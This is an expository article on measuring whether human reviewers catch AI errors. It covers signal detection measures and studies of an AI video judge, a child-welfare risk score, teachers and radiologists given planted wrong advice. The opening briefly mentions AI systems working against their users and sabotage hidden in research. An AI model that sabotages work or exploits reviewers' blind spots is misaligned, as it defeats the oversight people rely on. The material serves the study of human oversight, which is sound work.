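# Measuring whether human reviewers catch AI errors, deception and sabotage

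## What it means to catch an AI error, and how catching is scored

In human oversight of AI, a person checks what an AI system produces or does and can correct or stop it. This reviewer might be a doctor who reads an AI diagnosis before acting on it, or a programmer who approves an AI system's code. Many safeguards for AI rely on the reviewer to notice when the system is wrong or is working against its user. To test whether reviewers notice, researchers plant known errors in the material and count how many the reviewers find. They have tested doctors, programmers and auditors, among others, with faults that range from a wrong score on a screen to sabotage hidden in research.

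### Nominal and effective oversight

Oversight is nominal when someone has the job of reviewing and the authority to intervene, and effective when the review measurably reduces the errors or harm that get through. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) also judge oversight by how much it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm, which can't be determined from an organisation chart.

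In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose four conditions for an effective reviewer. The person needs causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and how to avert it, self-control, and fitting intentions. A reviewer whose stop button doesn't work lacks causal power, and Sterz and colleagues call such a button a "pseudo-option". Someone watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles can fail to meet the self-control condition if the work is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.

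Adding a reviewer can also make results worse, because people sometimes "correct" output that was right. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, gives the example of an imaginary diagnostic tool that is right 90% of the time, overseen by doctors who are right 80% of the time. The doctors would have difficulty knowing which of its answers to overrule. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, suggest two possible standards for success. One is that the human and the AI together do better than the AI alone, and the other is that they do no worse than the human alone. A reviewer who lowers an excellent system's accuracy to slightly above human level would meet the second standard but not the first.

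Nominal oversight affects public opinion more than it affects errors. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 participants to rate the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants rated decisions by an algorithm alone as less fair than decisions by a human, but the gap vanished overall when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even minimally. The public's comfort with a reviewed system is therefore weak evidence that the review works. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025) also warned that simply adding a human to an automated decision does not ensure better outcomes.

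### Why the errors have to be planted

The detection rate is the number of faulty items reviewers flag divided by the number of faulty items they saw. When errors occur naturally, nobody knows the second number. Suppose a hospital's radiologists correctly overturn 40 AI readings in a month. They caught 80% of the AI's mistakes if it made 50, but only 10% if it made 400, and the hospital's log would look the same either way. Having a second, more careful team re-check a sample helps, but that team will miss some errors too.

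*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) reports a natural error that human experts missed. EduPanel is an AI judge that rates teaching videos. In one video on meiosis, the narrator places the copying of DNA in Prophase I, when it happens earlier, before division begins. All twelve human experts who watched the video accepted the explanation as essentially correct. EduPanel pointed out the mistake, which would not have appeared in a record based on the experts' reviews alone.

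When experimenters plant faults, they know where every one is, so they can calculate the fraction that reviewers catch. But planted faults may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, so this detection rate applies only to the faults in the test.

### The parts of a planted-error experiment

Dong and colleagues also ran a planted-error test. They used 12 videos on physics, biology, mathematics and computer science, each rated from 1 to 5 on ten qualities such as factual accuracy, visual design and pacing, which gave 120 ratings to check. Twelve experts, all with teaching experience, first rated the videos without AI. In a second round they saw EduPanel's score and reasons for each rating, marked how far they agreed with it on a five-point scale, and could revise their own rating.

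The researchers planted errors by changing 34 of EduPanel's 120 scores by at least two points. They later dropped eight, keeping only errors that an expert could verify from the video and on which the experts' consensus was clear. Of the 26 that remained, 9 were too generous and 17 too harsh. This screening makes the test fair but probably also easier, because it removes ambiguous cases. Experts caught larger errors more often, finding 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors.

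An experiment also needs correct items, because otherwise a reviewer who objected to everything would get perfect marks. In this experiment, the correct items were 80 unaltered scores within one point of a reference score. The researchers excluded six unaltered scores that were further off, because these were natural errors and would have confounded the comparison.

What reviewers know beforehand can change what they find. Dong and colleagues told the experts that "the assistant can be wrong—verify, don't copy", but not that anyone had tampered with the scores. Someone who knows there are planted errors will look for them. Even a general warning can have an effect. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026) reports that, in a simulated medical task with non-experts, a warning reduced how much people adopted an AI system's bias. A test that gives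 every reviewer a strong warning may therefore overstate how well people oversee AI without one.

Study designers also choose how long reviewers get, and a time limit may not affect all reviewers equally. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), people solved word puzzles with different kinds of AI help. Those who got only a recommendation averaged 28.9 seconds per decision, while those who got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation averaged 48.5. A 30-second limit would have hurt the second group far more.

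Finally the experimenter needs a scoring rule for what counts as a catch. In the EduPanel study an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counted as a flag. On that rule the experts flagged 44% of planted errors and 10% of correct outputs. With twelve experts per item, the counts come to roughly these:

| | Expert flags it | Expert lets it pass | Ratings in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted error | 137 (hits) | 175 (misses) | 312 |
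| Correct output | 96 (false alarms) | 864 (correct acceptances) | 960 |

### Suspecting, identifying, correcting and spoiling

A flag in this study means that the expert doubted a score, not that the expert knew what was wrong. Identification is a stricter standard because the reviewer has to name the specific fault, and the experimenter has to check the answer against what was planted. The distinction is small for a one-to-five rating, where little can be wrong except the number, but large for a long computer program or a research paper, because a reviewer can doubt the work as a whole without ever finding the fault.

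Correcting an error is a further step, in which the reviewer fixes the output or stops it from taking effect. Reviewers can also introduce errors by changing output that was correct. An experiment that counts only flags measures neither, though both affect how much harm gets past review.

Dong and colleagues found that experts then revised their own rating in 21% of the 312 cases with a planted error and in 17% of the 960 cases with a correct output. They conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their own rating. That description is accurate, but the 21% is not a correction rate, and a low figure is not in itself a failure to act. If an expert's first-round rating was sound and EduPanel's altered score was wrong, leaving the rating alone was the correct response. The direction of the revisions is more informative. Among the revised ratings on planted errors, 17%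 (about 11 of some 66) moved towards the planted score and away from the reference, so the false advice did mislead some experts, though not many.

The experts had also formed a view before they saw the AI's answer, an advantage reviewers often lack. A reviewer who sees the answer first is more exposed to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Sterz and colleagues quote a description of this bias as using the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

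Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, the system fails to flag a problem and the person relying on it doesn't notice or act. In an error of commission, the system gives wrong advice and the person follows it despite available evidence against it. For example, if an AI tool marks suspected bleeding on head scans, a radiologist who doesn't look further and misses an unmarked bleed makes an error of omission, while one who diagnoses a bleed because the tool marked healthy tissue makes an error of commission. EduPanel always displayed a score, so the experts who followed a planted score made errors of commission, and the study provides little evidence about omissions.

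### Sensitivity and the threshold for objecting

A detection rate alone can't show whether a reviewer is good at telling errors from correct work or just flags a lot of it. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise, addresses this by using the detection rate H and the false-alarm rate F together.

In the theory, each item produces some suspicion in the reviewer, who objects when it exceeds a threshold. In the common version, set out in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), suspicion follows one normal distribution (a bell curve) for sound items and another of the same width for faulty ones. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. When d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the reviewer is guessing.

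Place the sound curve at 0, the faulty curve at d′ and the threshold at k. Write z for the inverse of the normal distribution, the function that turns a proportion into a position on the curve. The share of sound items above the threshold is F, which gives z(F) = −k. The share of faulty items above it is H, which gives z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting one from the other removes the threshold:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

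Response bias, written c, is the distance from the point midway between the curves to the threshold, or k − d′/2. In terms of the two rates:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A positive c means that the reviewer wants a good deal of evidence before objecting, and a negative c means that the reviewer objects readily. For the EduPanel experts, z(0.44) is about −0.15 and z(0.10) about −1.28. So d′ = −0.15 + 1.28 = 1.13, and c = −½(−0.15 − 1.28), or about 0.72. They could tell bad scores from good ones moderately well, and they were slow to object. (These are figures for the group. Pooling people with different thresholds tends to understate how sensitive the typical individual is.)

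A second, more suspicious group might catch 90% of the faults and wrongly flag 56% of the sound items. Its d′ is also 1.13, but its c is −0.72. If half the items are faulty, both groups judge 67% of items correctly, but the first misses 56% of the faults and the second misses 10%. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models as overseers, makes the related point that accuracy can rise either because the overseer is better at telling faulty items from sound ones or because it has become more suspicious. Trouble telling them apart and the wrong level of suspicion need different remedies.

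A reviewer who catches every fault has H = 1, and z(1) is infinite, so d′ can't be calculated without a correction. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common one, which adds half a hit to the count and one to the number of items, so that ten catches out of ten become 10.5/11, or about 95%. The same adjustment applies to false alarms. With only ten items per person, the choice of correction can noticeably change an individual's d′.

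Is a c of 0.72 too cautious? That depends on what the mistakes cost. As *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains, the best threshold follows from the costs and benefits of each outcome. In the standard theory, a reviewer should object once the evidence is more likely to come from a faulty item than from a sound one by a factor of

(sound items ÷ faulty items) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

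A positive c doesn't prove that reviewers are complacent. The EduPanel experts objected when the evidence favored a fault by a factor of about 2.2 (e raised to the power c × d′). There were 80 sound items and 26 faulty ones, so if misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best factor was about 3.1 and the experts were a little too quick to object. If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, the best factor drops to about 1 and they were much too slow.

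### AUROC, and how many flags are correct

Both formulas depend on the experimenter's threshold for counting a rating as a flag. If Dong and colleagues had also counted an agreement rating of 3 as a flag, H and F would both have been at least as high. AUROC, the "area under the receiver operating characteristic", doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty item gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The receiver operating characteristic is the curve of H plotted against F for every possible threshold.

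For the EduPanel experts, the AUROC was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.80). A d′ of 1.13 would imply an AUROC of about 0.79 if the two bell curves were exactly right, so the two measures agree well. One researcher had set the reference scores after reading EduPanel's comments, which is a real weakness, but the AUROC stayed at 0.77 or 0.78 when those scores were replaced with averages and other summaries of the experts' unaided ratings. The result therefore seems fairly robust, though the study used only twelve videos.

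None of these measures gives the thing a busy organisation may most want to know, which is how often a flag is correct. That depends on the base rate p, the share of all items that are faulty:

share of flags that are correct = Hp ÷ [Hp + F(1 − p)]

In the EduPanel comparison about a quarter of the items were faulty, and some 59% of the flags were correct. With the same reviewers and the same H and F, but rarer errors, the picture changes fast:

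| Base rate | Faulty items in 10,000 | Caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24.5% (as in the study) | 2,453 | 1,079 | 755 | 59% |
| 5% | 500 | 220 | 950 | 19% |
| 1% | 100 | 44 | 990 | 4% |

At a base rate of 1%, someone has to look into more than a thousand flags to find 44 real errors, and reviewers miss another 56. The calculation assumes that reviewers behave the same when errors are rare, which is doubtful.

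### The case for signal detection theory, and where it runs out

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that research on oversight should adopt this framework. Laws and guidelines call for oversight that reliably reduces risk, and reliable detection is central to this because reviewers can hardly reduce the risk from an error they don't notice. Detection depends on sensitivity and response bias, and different features of the task, the system and the person may affect each. Clearer evidence on the screen should mostly improve sensitivity. Productivity targets that reward quick acceptance, which Gaube and colleagues list among the obstacles to oversight, would presumably raise the threshold for objecting instead. If reviewers miss errors because of these targets, more training in spotting errors may not help much.

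Benk and Miller's experiment gives this some support. Their 290 participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, either without AI help or with one of four AI designs, and the AI was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and the design had no main effect on sensitivity (d′). But in all three designs that included a recommendation, people needed less evidence to accept that the theme was present: their threshold (c) was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than that of people working alone. Measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed this shift. People with more knowledge of the task had higher sensitivity, but their thresholds were no different. These results may not carry over to oversight, because a "hit" in this experiment meant finding a theme in the words, not catching an AI error.

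The framework requires a fact about which items are faulty. There usually is one when a diagnosis is wrong. Langer, Baum and Schlicker also want to cover unfair outputs, and accept that the experimenter must then choose a standard of fairness. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) point out in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that there are several definitions of fairness and no system can satisfy them all at once. The same reviewer, making the same decisions, could therefore have a high d′ under one definition and a low one under another. Psychologists who study discrimination face a similar measurement problem. Jakob (2026) notes in *Detecting Gender Discrimination* that researchers have often described the perception of discrimination in signal detection terms while speculating about the role of sensitivity.

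Detecting an error is also separate from intervening. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, while intervention has its own requirements, including authority, skill, willingness and an available action that would help. A reviewer with an excellent d′ but no power to stop anything provides only nominal oversight. Testing real reviewers in their real setting is also expensive, and Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that results may not transfer from one context to another and that it is unclear how often to repeat a test as systems and staff change.

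Some problems don't show up in any single item. A hiring system might treat each applicant in a defensible way and still favour one group across a thousand decisions. A system can also get worse gradually. Schlicker and colleagues had 48 physicians and final-year medical students classify heart sounds with an AI system whose accuracy fell in steps from 90% to zero. Once the decline began, the participants did better than the AI, so they must have overruled or disregarded some of its wrong answers. Afterwards, only six reported, without prompting, that the system had become less reliable. A detection rate for individual heart sounds would have counted the errors participants caught, but it would not have shown that most of them hadn't realised the system was failing. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed to notice such a decline, because they can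 track results across many patients.

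## Hotline staff and teachers correcting wrong scores

In the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, participants made up for a failing AI system, mostly without realising that it was failing. Staff at a US child-welfare hotline seem to have done much the same with real families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines what happened when a software fault showed these workers wrong risk scores. Their decisions matched the correct scores better than the ones on their screens, which is an unusually good result for human oversight. Participants did worse in two laboratory experiments and a test of Greek teachers, and the differences between the studies suggest some reasons why.

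### A software fault at a child-welfare hotline

When someone phones Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to report possible child abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to "screen in" the report (send a social worker to investigate). In August 2016 the county began giving call workers a risk score from 1 to 20. The score comes from two statistical models that use public records, such as a family's history with welfare services and the courts. One estimates how likely each child is to be placed in care outside the home, and the other estimates how likely someone is to call about the child again. The worker sees the highest score that either model gives any child in the case. If a child's score for out-of-home care is 18 or more, the case is labeled a "mandatory screen-in", but the worker can still decline to investigate if a supervisor agrees.

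The fault was in the live database queries, some of which wrongly returned zeros, so a score could leave out history that was in the family's records. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the score each worker saw with the score the case should have had. The two were usually equal or close, but some were far apart. This created a natural experiment, because cases with the same displayed score included some where it was right, some where it was too low and some where it was too high. Workers who only followed the displayed score would have investigated all three kinds at the same rate. A randomised trial would have been unethical, since it would mean deliberately giving staff wrong information about children at risk.

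The analysis covers 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017. It leaves out calls that the law required the county to investigate, because workers had no choice about those.

The staff did use the score, which matters because a worker who ignores a tool can't be misled by it. They screened in about 45% of reports both before and after the tool arrived, probably because the county investigates as many cases as it has resources for, but they chose different ones. Among cases that properly belonged in the mandatory group, the share they screened in rose from 58% to 71%.

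When the score was wrong, they did the following:

| On the screen | Cases | Share that staff screened in |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15 | Score too low | almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | Score correct or too high | around 30% |
| "Mandatory screen-in" | All cases with the label | 66% |
| "Mandatory screen-in" | Cases that should not have had the label | 57% |

Staff coped well with scores that were too low. Among cases that should have had the mandatory label, they screened in about the same share whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed score for out-of-home care was more than 12 points too low. The investigations also tended to be worthwhile. Where the screen had shown an underestimate between 11 and 15, social workers went on to open a case for more than half of the families they investigated, compared with 15% for other families with a score in that range. (This only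 covers families that staff chose to investigate. Nobody knows what a visit to the others would have found.)

Staff were worse at rejecting scores that were too high. They turned down 43% of the wrong mandatory labels and 34% of all mandatory labels, so they must have turned down somewhat less than 34% of the correct ones. If turning down a label counts as a flag, this gives a sensitivity (d′) of at least 0.24, and only about 0.5 even if half of all the labels were wrong. The same calculation for underestimates between 11 and 15 gives roughly 0.8. These figures are rough because the errors varied in size. But De-Arteaga and colleagues were also surprised to find no clear sign that staff corrected excessive scores below the top of the scale.

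The difference may arise partly because workers had reason to want strong evidence before going below the score. Rejecting a mandatory label requires a supervisor's approval, and missing a child in danger is presumably worse than making an unnecessary visit. A score that is too low may also be easier to notice, because workers can read the records the tool missed, whereas the only evidence against a high score may be that the file contains little of concern.

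### What the staff could see besides the score

De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to other information was a key reason for the good result. Workers had heard the allegation and could open the county's data system, which held the correct history even when the tool was using zeros. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the raw records.

The tool didn't explain its scores, and it's unclear whether an explanation would have helped. A list of the inputs might have let workers spot the fault. But workers might also have relied on the list instead of opening the original records, and then they would probably have missed more underestimates.

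None of this shows that anyone detected an error in the tool. A worker who judges from the file that a family is at high risk, and gives the score only some weight, will screen in more of the underestimated cases without suspecting that the score is wrong. In a 2022 revision with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova use the term "corrective overrides", which fits because it describes the decision and not what the worker knew. The oversight was effective, but the county did not learn from it that its software was broken.

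The standard of correctness is also weaker here than in a planted-error experiment. The "correct" score is only what the model would have predicted with the right inputs, and a worker who departed from it might have had good reasons based on information missing from those inputs.

### Two laboratory tasks

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) found that people who could adjust recommendations made them slightly worse. The 292 participants, many of them students in Zurich, predicted how American high-school students had ranked on a national maths test. Each student's profile contained nine facts, such as family income group, favourite subject and the number of friends not going to college. For each of 20 students, the participant received a recommendation from either a statistical model or another person. The researchers matched the two sources to within two percentiles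 and told participants that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average.

Participants were randomly assigned to two groups: 108 had to accept the recommendations, and 184 could change them. They were paid for the accuracy of one prediction, picked at random. They earned 15 Swiss francs if it was within 5 percentiles of the truth, less if it was further off, and nothing if it was off by more than 25 percentiles. They got no feedback on their accuracy during the experiment.

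The 184 participants changed 63% of the recommendations, but their final predictions were slightly less accurate than those of the group that couldn't intervene. They were off by 18.0 percentiles on average, against 17.4, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). Sele and Chugunova classed the worst quarter of recommendations, those at least 26 percentiles off, as large errors. Participants changed 60% of these and 64% of the others, so their sensitivity to large errors was about zero. When they did change a recommendation, they moved it by 9.6 percentiles if the error was large and 11.3 if it was smaller. They were as likely to change the model's recommendations as a person's, but made smaller changes to the model's.

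The human monitors failed as an "emergency brake", as Sele and Chugunova conclude, but the task gave them little chance to succeed. Participants had the same nine facts about each student as the model. When a sensible prediction from those facts is 30 percentiles off, the most likely reason is that the student did unusually well or badly for someone with that profile, and nothing on the screen would show this. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish diagnosis, where a person can in principle know the truth at the time, from forecasting tasks like this one, where some error is unavoidable.

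Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022), in *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good*, used a task where the error did leave a trace. (A credence good is something whose quality the buyer can't judge, even after using it.) They showed 1,263 US crowdworkers images of between 942 and 3,084 dots. In each of 16 rounds, participants guessed the number of dots, saw an algorithm's estimate, and guessed again. They had 60 seconds for each guess, too little time to count the dots. The algorithm counted the dots in three small patches and scaled up. But the patches were always near the edges and the dots were denser in the middle, so its estimates were much too low. A perfect guess earned 15 cents, and each dot of error took off a fiftieth of a cent. Participants were paid for both guesses, so they could earn up to $4.80 on top of a fixed 90 cents.

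One group got only the estimate. A second group also got an explanation of the method, with the patches marked on the image. A third learned the true number after every round, and a fourth got both kinds of help. Both the explanation and learning the true number moved people away from the algorithm's estimate, but only learning the true number made their answers more accurate. People who got both kinds of help did not do significantly better than those who got neither.

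In 2022 Biermann and colleagues reported that the explanation lowered performance. In a revised version, *Advised by an Algorithm*, Biermann, Horton and Walter (2025) say more cautiously that explanation "does not improve performance" and may hurt it, because the harm shrinks a good deal when they exclude implausibly low guesses. They think the explanation helped people detect a bias but not correct it. Correcting it was hard because people who knew that the estimate was too low still didn't know how many dots there were. In the group with only an explanation, the algorithm was also better on average than the participants' own guesses in 13 of the 16 rounds, so for many of them moving away from the biased estimate was a mistake.

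The benefit of seeing the true number is also hard to interpret. As Biermann and colleagues acknowledge, someone who learns that the last image had 2,000 dots has a good starting point for the next one, whatever they think of the algorithm. The improvement may therefore not reflect better judgement of the algorithm at all.

The revised paper adds 302 participants who got both kinds of help and saw two kinds of image in turn. In half the images the dots were spread evenly, which made the algorithm accurate. People followed its advice more closely on those images, and seeing it do well there did not make them trust it more on the others. This is some evidence that people can learn when to rely on a tool. But an accurate estimate also lies closer to any sensible guess, so part of the pattern would appear even if people ignored the algorithm, and the hotline data have the same ambiguity.

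### Teachers and a wrong grade

People in both laboratory tasks had to judge something they couldn't work out. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, removed this difficulty. They recruited 1,339 serving teachers in Greece, with about 20 years of experience on average. Each teacher saw one student exercise in their own subject, with a list marking each of its five answers as correct or incorrect. Someone had supposedly already given the work 5 out of 10, which was always the wrong score.

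The experiment randomly varied the number of correct answers on the list and the stated source of the suggested grade of 5. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the fair grade was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. The others saw one correct answer, so the fair grade was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The 5 was labeled as coming from either "a colleague" or "an algorithmic grading system", but only the label differed. Each teacher then entered the grade they thought the work deserved. The researchers gave €0.50 to charity for every completed survey but offered no reward for accuracy.

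The outcome is what they call the grading fairness gap:

gap = |teacher's grade − fair grade|

For work that deserved an 8, a teacher who left the 5 in place had a gap of 3, and one who changed it to 8 had a gap of 0. Grading too high also counted, so a teacher who gave a 10 had a gap of 2.

| Suggested grade of 5 | Average gap, colleague label | Average gap, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
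|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair grade 8) | 1.384 | 1.584 | +0.300 (0.104 to 0.496) |
| Too lenient (fair grade 2) | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.108 (−0.627 to 0.412) |

When a grade was too harsh, teachers left more of the error in place if they thought the grade came from an AI system rather than a colleague. Goulas and colleagues report that the remaining gap was 22% larger, which is the adjusted difference divided by the average gap under the colleague label. The adjustment accounts for factors including the teacher's subject, county, age, experience and usual leniency. Without it, the averages differ by only 0.20 points, or about 14%. The adjusted interval runs from roughly 8% to 36%, so the direction of the effect is fairly secure but its size is uncertain.

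The label also mattered less than the general failure to correct. Even when teachers thought that a colleague had made the mistake, they ended up about 1.4 points away from the fair grade, which was two points for each tick on the screen. It is unclear how much the suggested 5 influenced them, because the study had no baseline group that saw a correct suggestion or no suggestion. Some teachers may have disagreed with the formula, for instance because they would give credit for effort. The study also can't provide a false-alarm rate, because every suggested grade was wrong.

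Goulas and colleagues write that teachers corrected lenient mistakes "equally well" under both labels, but teachers corrected them less well than harsh ones, leaving larger gaps. Silicon Canals, an online publication, suggests that this is because teachers tend to raise grades. Doing so helps correct a harsh grade on work that deserves an 8, but makes a lenient grade on work that deserves a 2 even less accurate.

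The data also don't show that the AI label had no effect on lenient grades, because the confidence interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. If we treat the two estimates in the table as independent, they differ by about 0.41 with a standard error of about 0.28, which isn't statistically significant. Goulas and colleagues also fitted a single model to all the teachers and report a significant difference between the two effects. The claim that people defer to AI only when it grades harshly therefore depends on that model and is worth replicating.

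### Who deferred, and why

The effect of the AI label on harsh grades was 0.463 points for teachers under 51, 0.442 for those with a master's degree or doctorate, 0.533 for humanities teachers and 0.486 for those who rated their own technological literacy highly. It was small and not significantly different from zero for older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and maths teachers, and those who rated their technological literacy lower. However, an effect that is significant in one group and not in another may still be similar in both. The confidence intervals overlap for some of these comparisons, and Goulas and colleagues advise caution. The results also don't establish that teachers who are more comfortable with technology are worse at overseeing it. The median self-rating was 4 on a scale from −5 to +5, so the "low" group may include many who thought themselves quite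 capable.

The authors' explanation is that harshness makes an AI grader seem competent. After giving their grade, teachers rated the supposed grader on ability, comprehension, fairness, intent and responsibility. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through some intermediate factor, perceived ability accounted for 73% of the effect of the AI label on harsh grades and perceived responsibility for 47%. (These add up to more than 100% because the analysis takes one factor at a time and the factors overlap.)

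The ratings don't fit this explanation well. The estimated effect of the AI label on the gap through perceived ability is positive. For the explanation to work, the label must raise perceived ability, and higher perceived ability must widen the gap. But teachers rated the AI grader as less able than the colleague in both scenarios, though by a smaller margin when the grade was harsh. Megalokonomou confirmed this to Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. If the AI label lowers perceived ability, the estimate can only be positive if higher perceived ability narrows the gap. That would mean teachers who thought more highly of the grader corrected the harsh grade more, which is the opposite of deference.

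The order of the questions is also a problem because a teacher who had just let a harsh grade stand had a reason to rate the grader well, as Silicon Canals notes. Asking for the grade first did keep the ratings from influencing it. Goulas and colleagues themselves call the analysis suggestive. The effect of the label on harsh grades is therefore reasonably well supported, but the reason for it is unknown. The same researchers have registered another trial, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (2025), to test whether explanations and information about context help teachers tell good AI advice from bad.

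### Why the hotline staff did better

Access to independent evidence probably best explains the differences between these groups. Hotline staff could read records that the tool had got wrong, while the students in Zurich had only the information the model had. The dot-guessers were in between, because they could see the middle of the image, which the algorithm never sampled, but couldn't turn what they saw into a number. Good evidence isn't enough, though, since the teachers had conclusive evidence and still left about half of the error in place.

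It may matter whether people form their own view before they see the AI's answer. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), by Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, participants judged defendants in simulated criminal cases, and wrong AI advice harmed their judgements more when they saw it before judging for themselves than when they saw it after. The teachers saw the wrong grade together with the work. But guessing first did not protect the dot-guessers, so the order can't fully explain the results either.

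The direction of the error also affected what people corrected. Hotline staff made up for low scores better than high ones, and teachers came closer to the fair grade when the suggestion was too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe similar research on judges in Maryland, who tended to discount sentencing recommendations that were mistakenly high but were more likely to go along with ones that were mistakenly low for violent offences. In all three cases, people seem to have corrected errors more readily when the correction led to an investigation, a better grade or a shorter sentence. The AI label weakened this tendency among the teachers without reversing it. A test that plants errors in only one direction could therefore make reviewers look much better or worse than they are.

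Real work has higher stakes than a laboratory task, which could help reviewers. A hotline worker's mistake can leave a child in danger, while a dot-guesser loses a few cents and a teacher in this survey lost nothing. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that people may behave differently with a hypothetical call than with a real allegation. But their study also used an easier standard of success than the laboratory studies, which measured how far each answer was from the truth. It measured whether decisions leaned towards the correct score across many cases, so staff can do well and still investigate 57% of the families wrongly given a mandatory label.

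Expertise is the hardest factor to judge. Sele and Chugunova say their result may depend on it, as well as on the tool's reliability and the reviewer's access to its inputs. They add that experts might rely on recommendations less than their participants did, which would make the results worse when the recommendations are good. The teachers were experienced and did poorly on an easy task. The hotline staff had more specific experience, because they had made the same decisions from the same records before there was a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers who joined after the tool arrived would do as well. If they wouldn't, oversight at the hotline could get worse as longer-serving staff leave, even if the tool stays the same.

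## Doctors given deliberately wrong AI advice

The hotline staff and the Greek teachers were all experienced, but only the hotline staff compensated well for wrong scores. Researchers have often given doctors deliberately wrong AI advice, which provides more evidence on how far expertise protects a reviewer. The wrong advice usually made the doctors' decisions worse, though in some experiments doctors overruled much of it.

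Most of these experiments record only the doctor's final decision. A doctor who ends up with the AI's wrong answer may have noticed nothing, or may have had doubts and complied anyway. Doctors also make mistakes without AI, so measuring how many mistakes the wrong advice added requires observing doctors working alone, which few of these experiments do.

### Wrong categories on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. For each mammogram, the supposed AI suggested a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale radiologists use to rate how suspicious an image looks. Its suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

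| Radiologists | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the 12 right. Inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely than either of the other groups to follow wrong suggestions that were too high. In practice, following such a suggestion could mean further tests for a healthy woman.

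When the AI's suggestion was right, radiologists in every group still chose a different category about a fifth of the time, which is a kind of false-alarm rate (middle column of the table). If choosing a different category counts as flagging an error, sensitivity (d′) was at least about 0 for the inexperienced group, 0.2 for the moderately experienced and 0.8 for the very experienced. These are minimums because a radiologist can reject a wrong suggestion and then choose another wrong category. Inexperienced radiologists may therefore have been almost unable to tell the AI's wrong suggestions from its right ones, even though they overruled it fairly often.

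The experiment did not test the radiologists without AI, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The correct suggestions probably helped somewhat, so the drop from about 80% overstates how much worse the radiologists did than they would have without AI. Nobody knows how many of the 12 mammograms they would have misread without it.

The experiment also used no real AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI product, which may differ from how they treat a tool they use every day. An earlier study, *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), used a similar design. It gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice that was sometimes inaccurate. Human experts had written all of the advice, but some of it was labeled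 as coming from an AI.

The radiologists' ratings don't show whether they failed to see the problem or saw it and deferred to the AI, but eye tracking gives some indication. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which the AI sometimes failed to flag a cancer. In those cases, the share of cancers that the typical reader found fell from 71% to 39%. Readers also made fewer fixations and had shorter gazes. This suggests that many of them missed the cancer because they searched less carefully, not because they saw it and deferred to the AI.

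### Explanations as a way to catch a biased model

Regulatory guidance has called for medical AI to explain its predictions, partly so that clinicians can catch its mistakes. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested whether such explanations help hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states do this. The clinicians read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays and laboratory results, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

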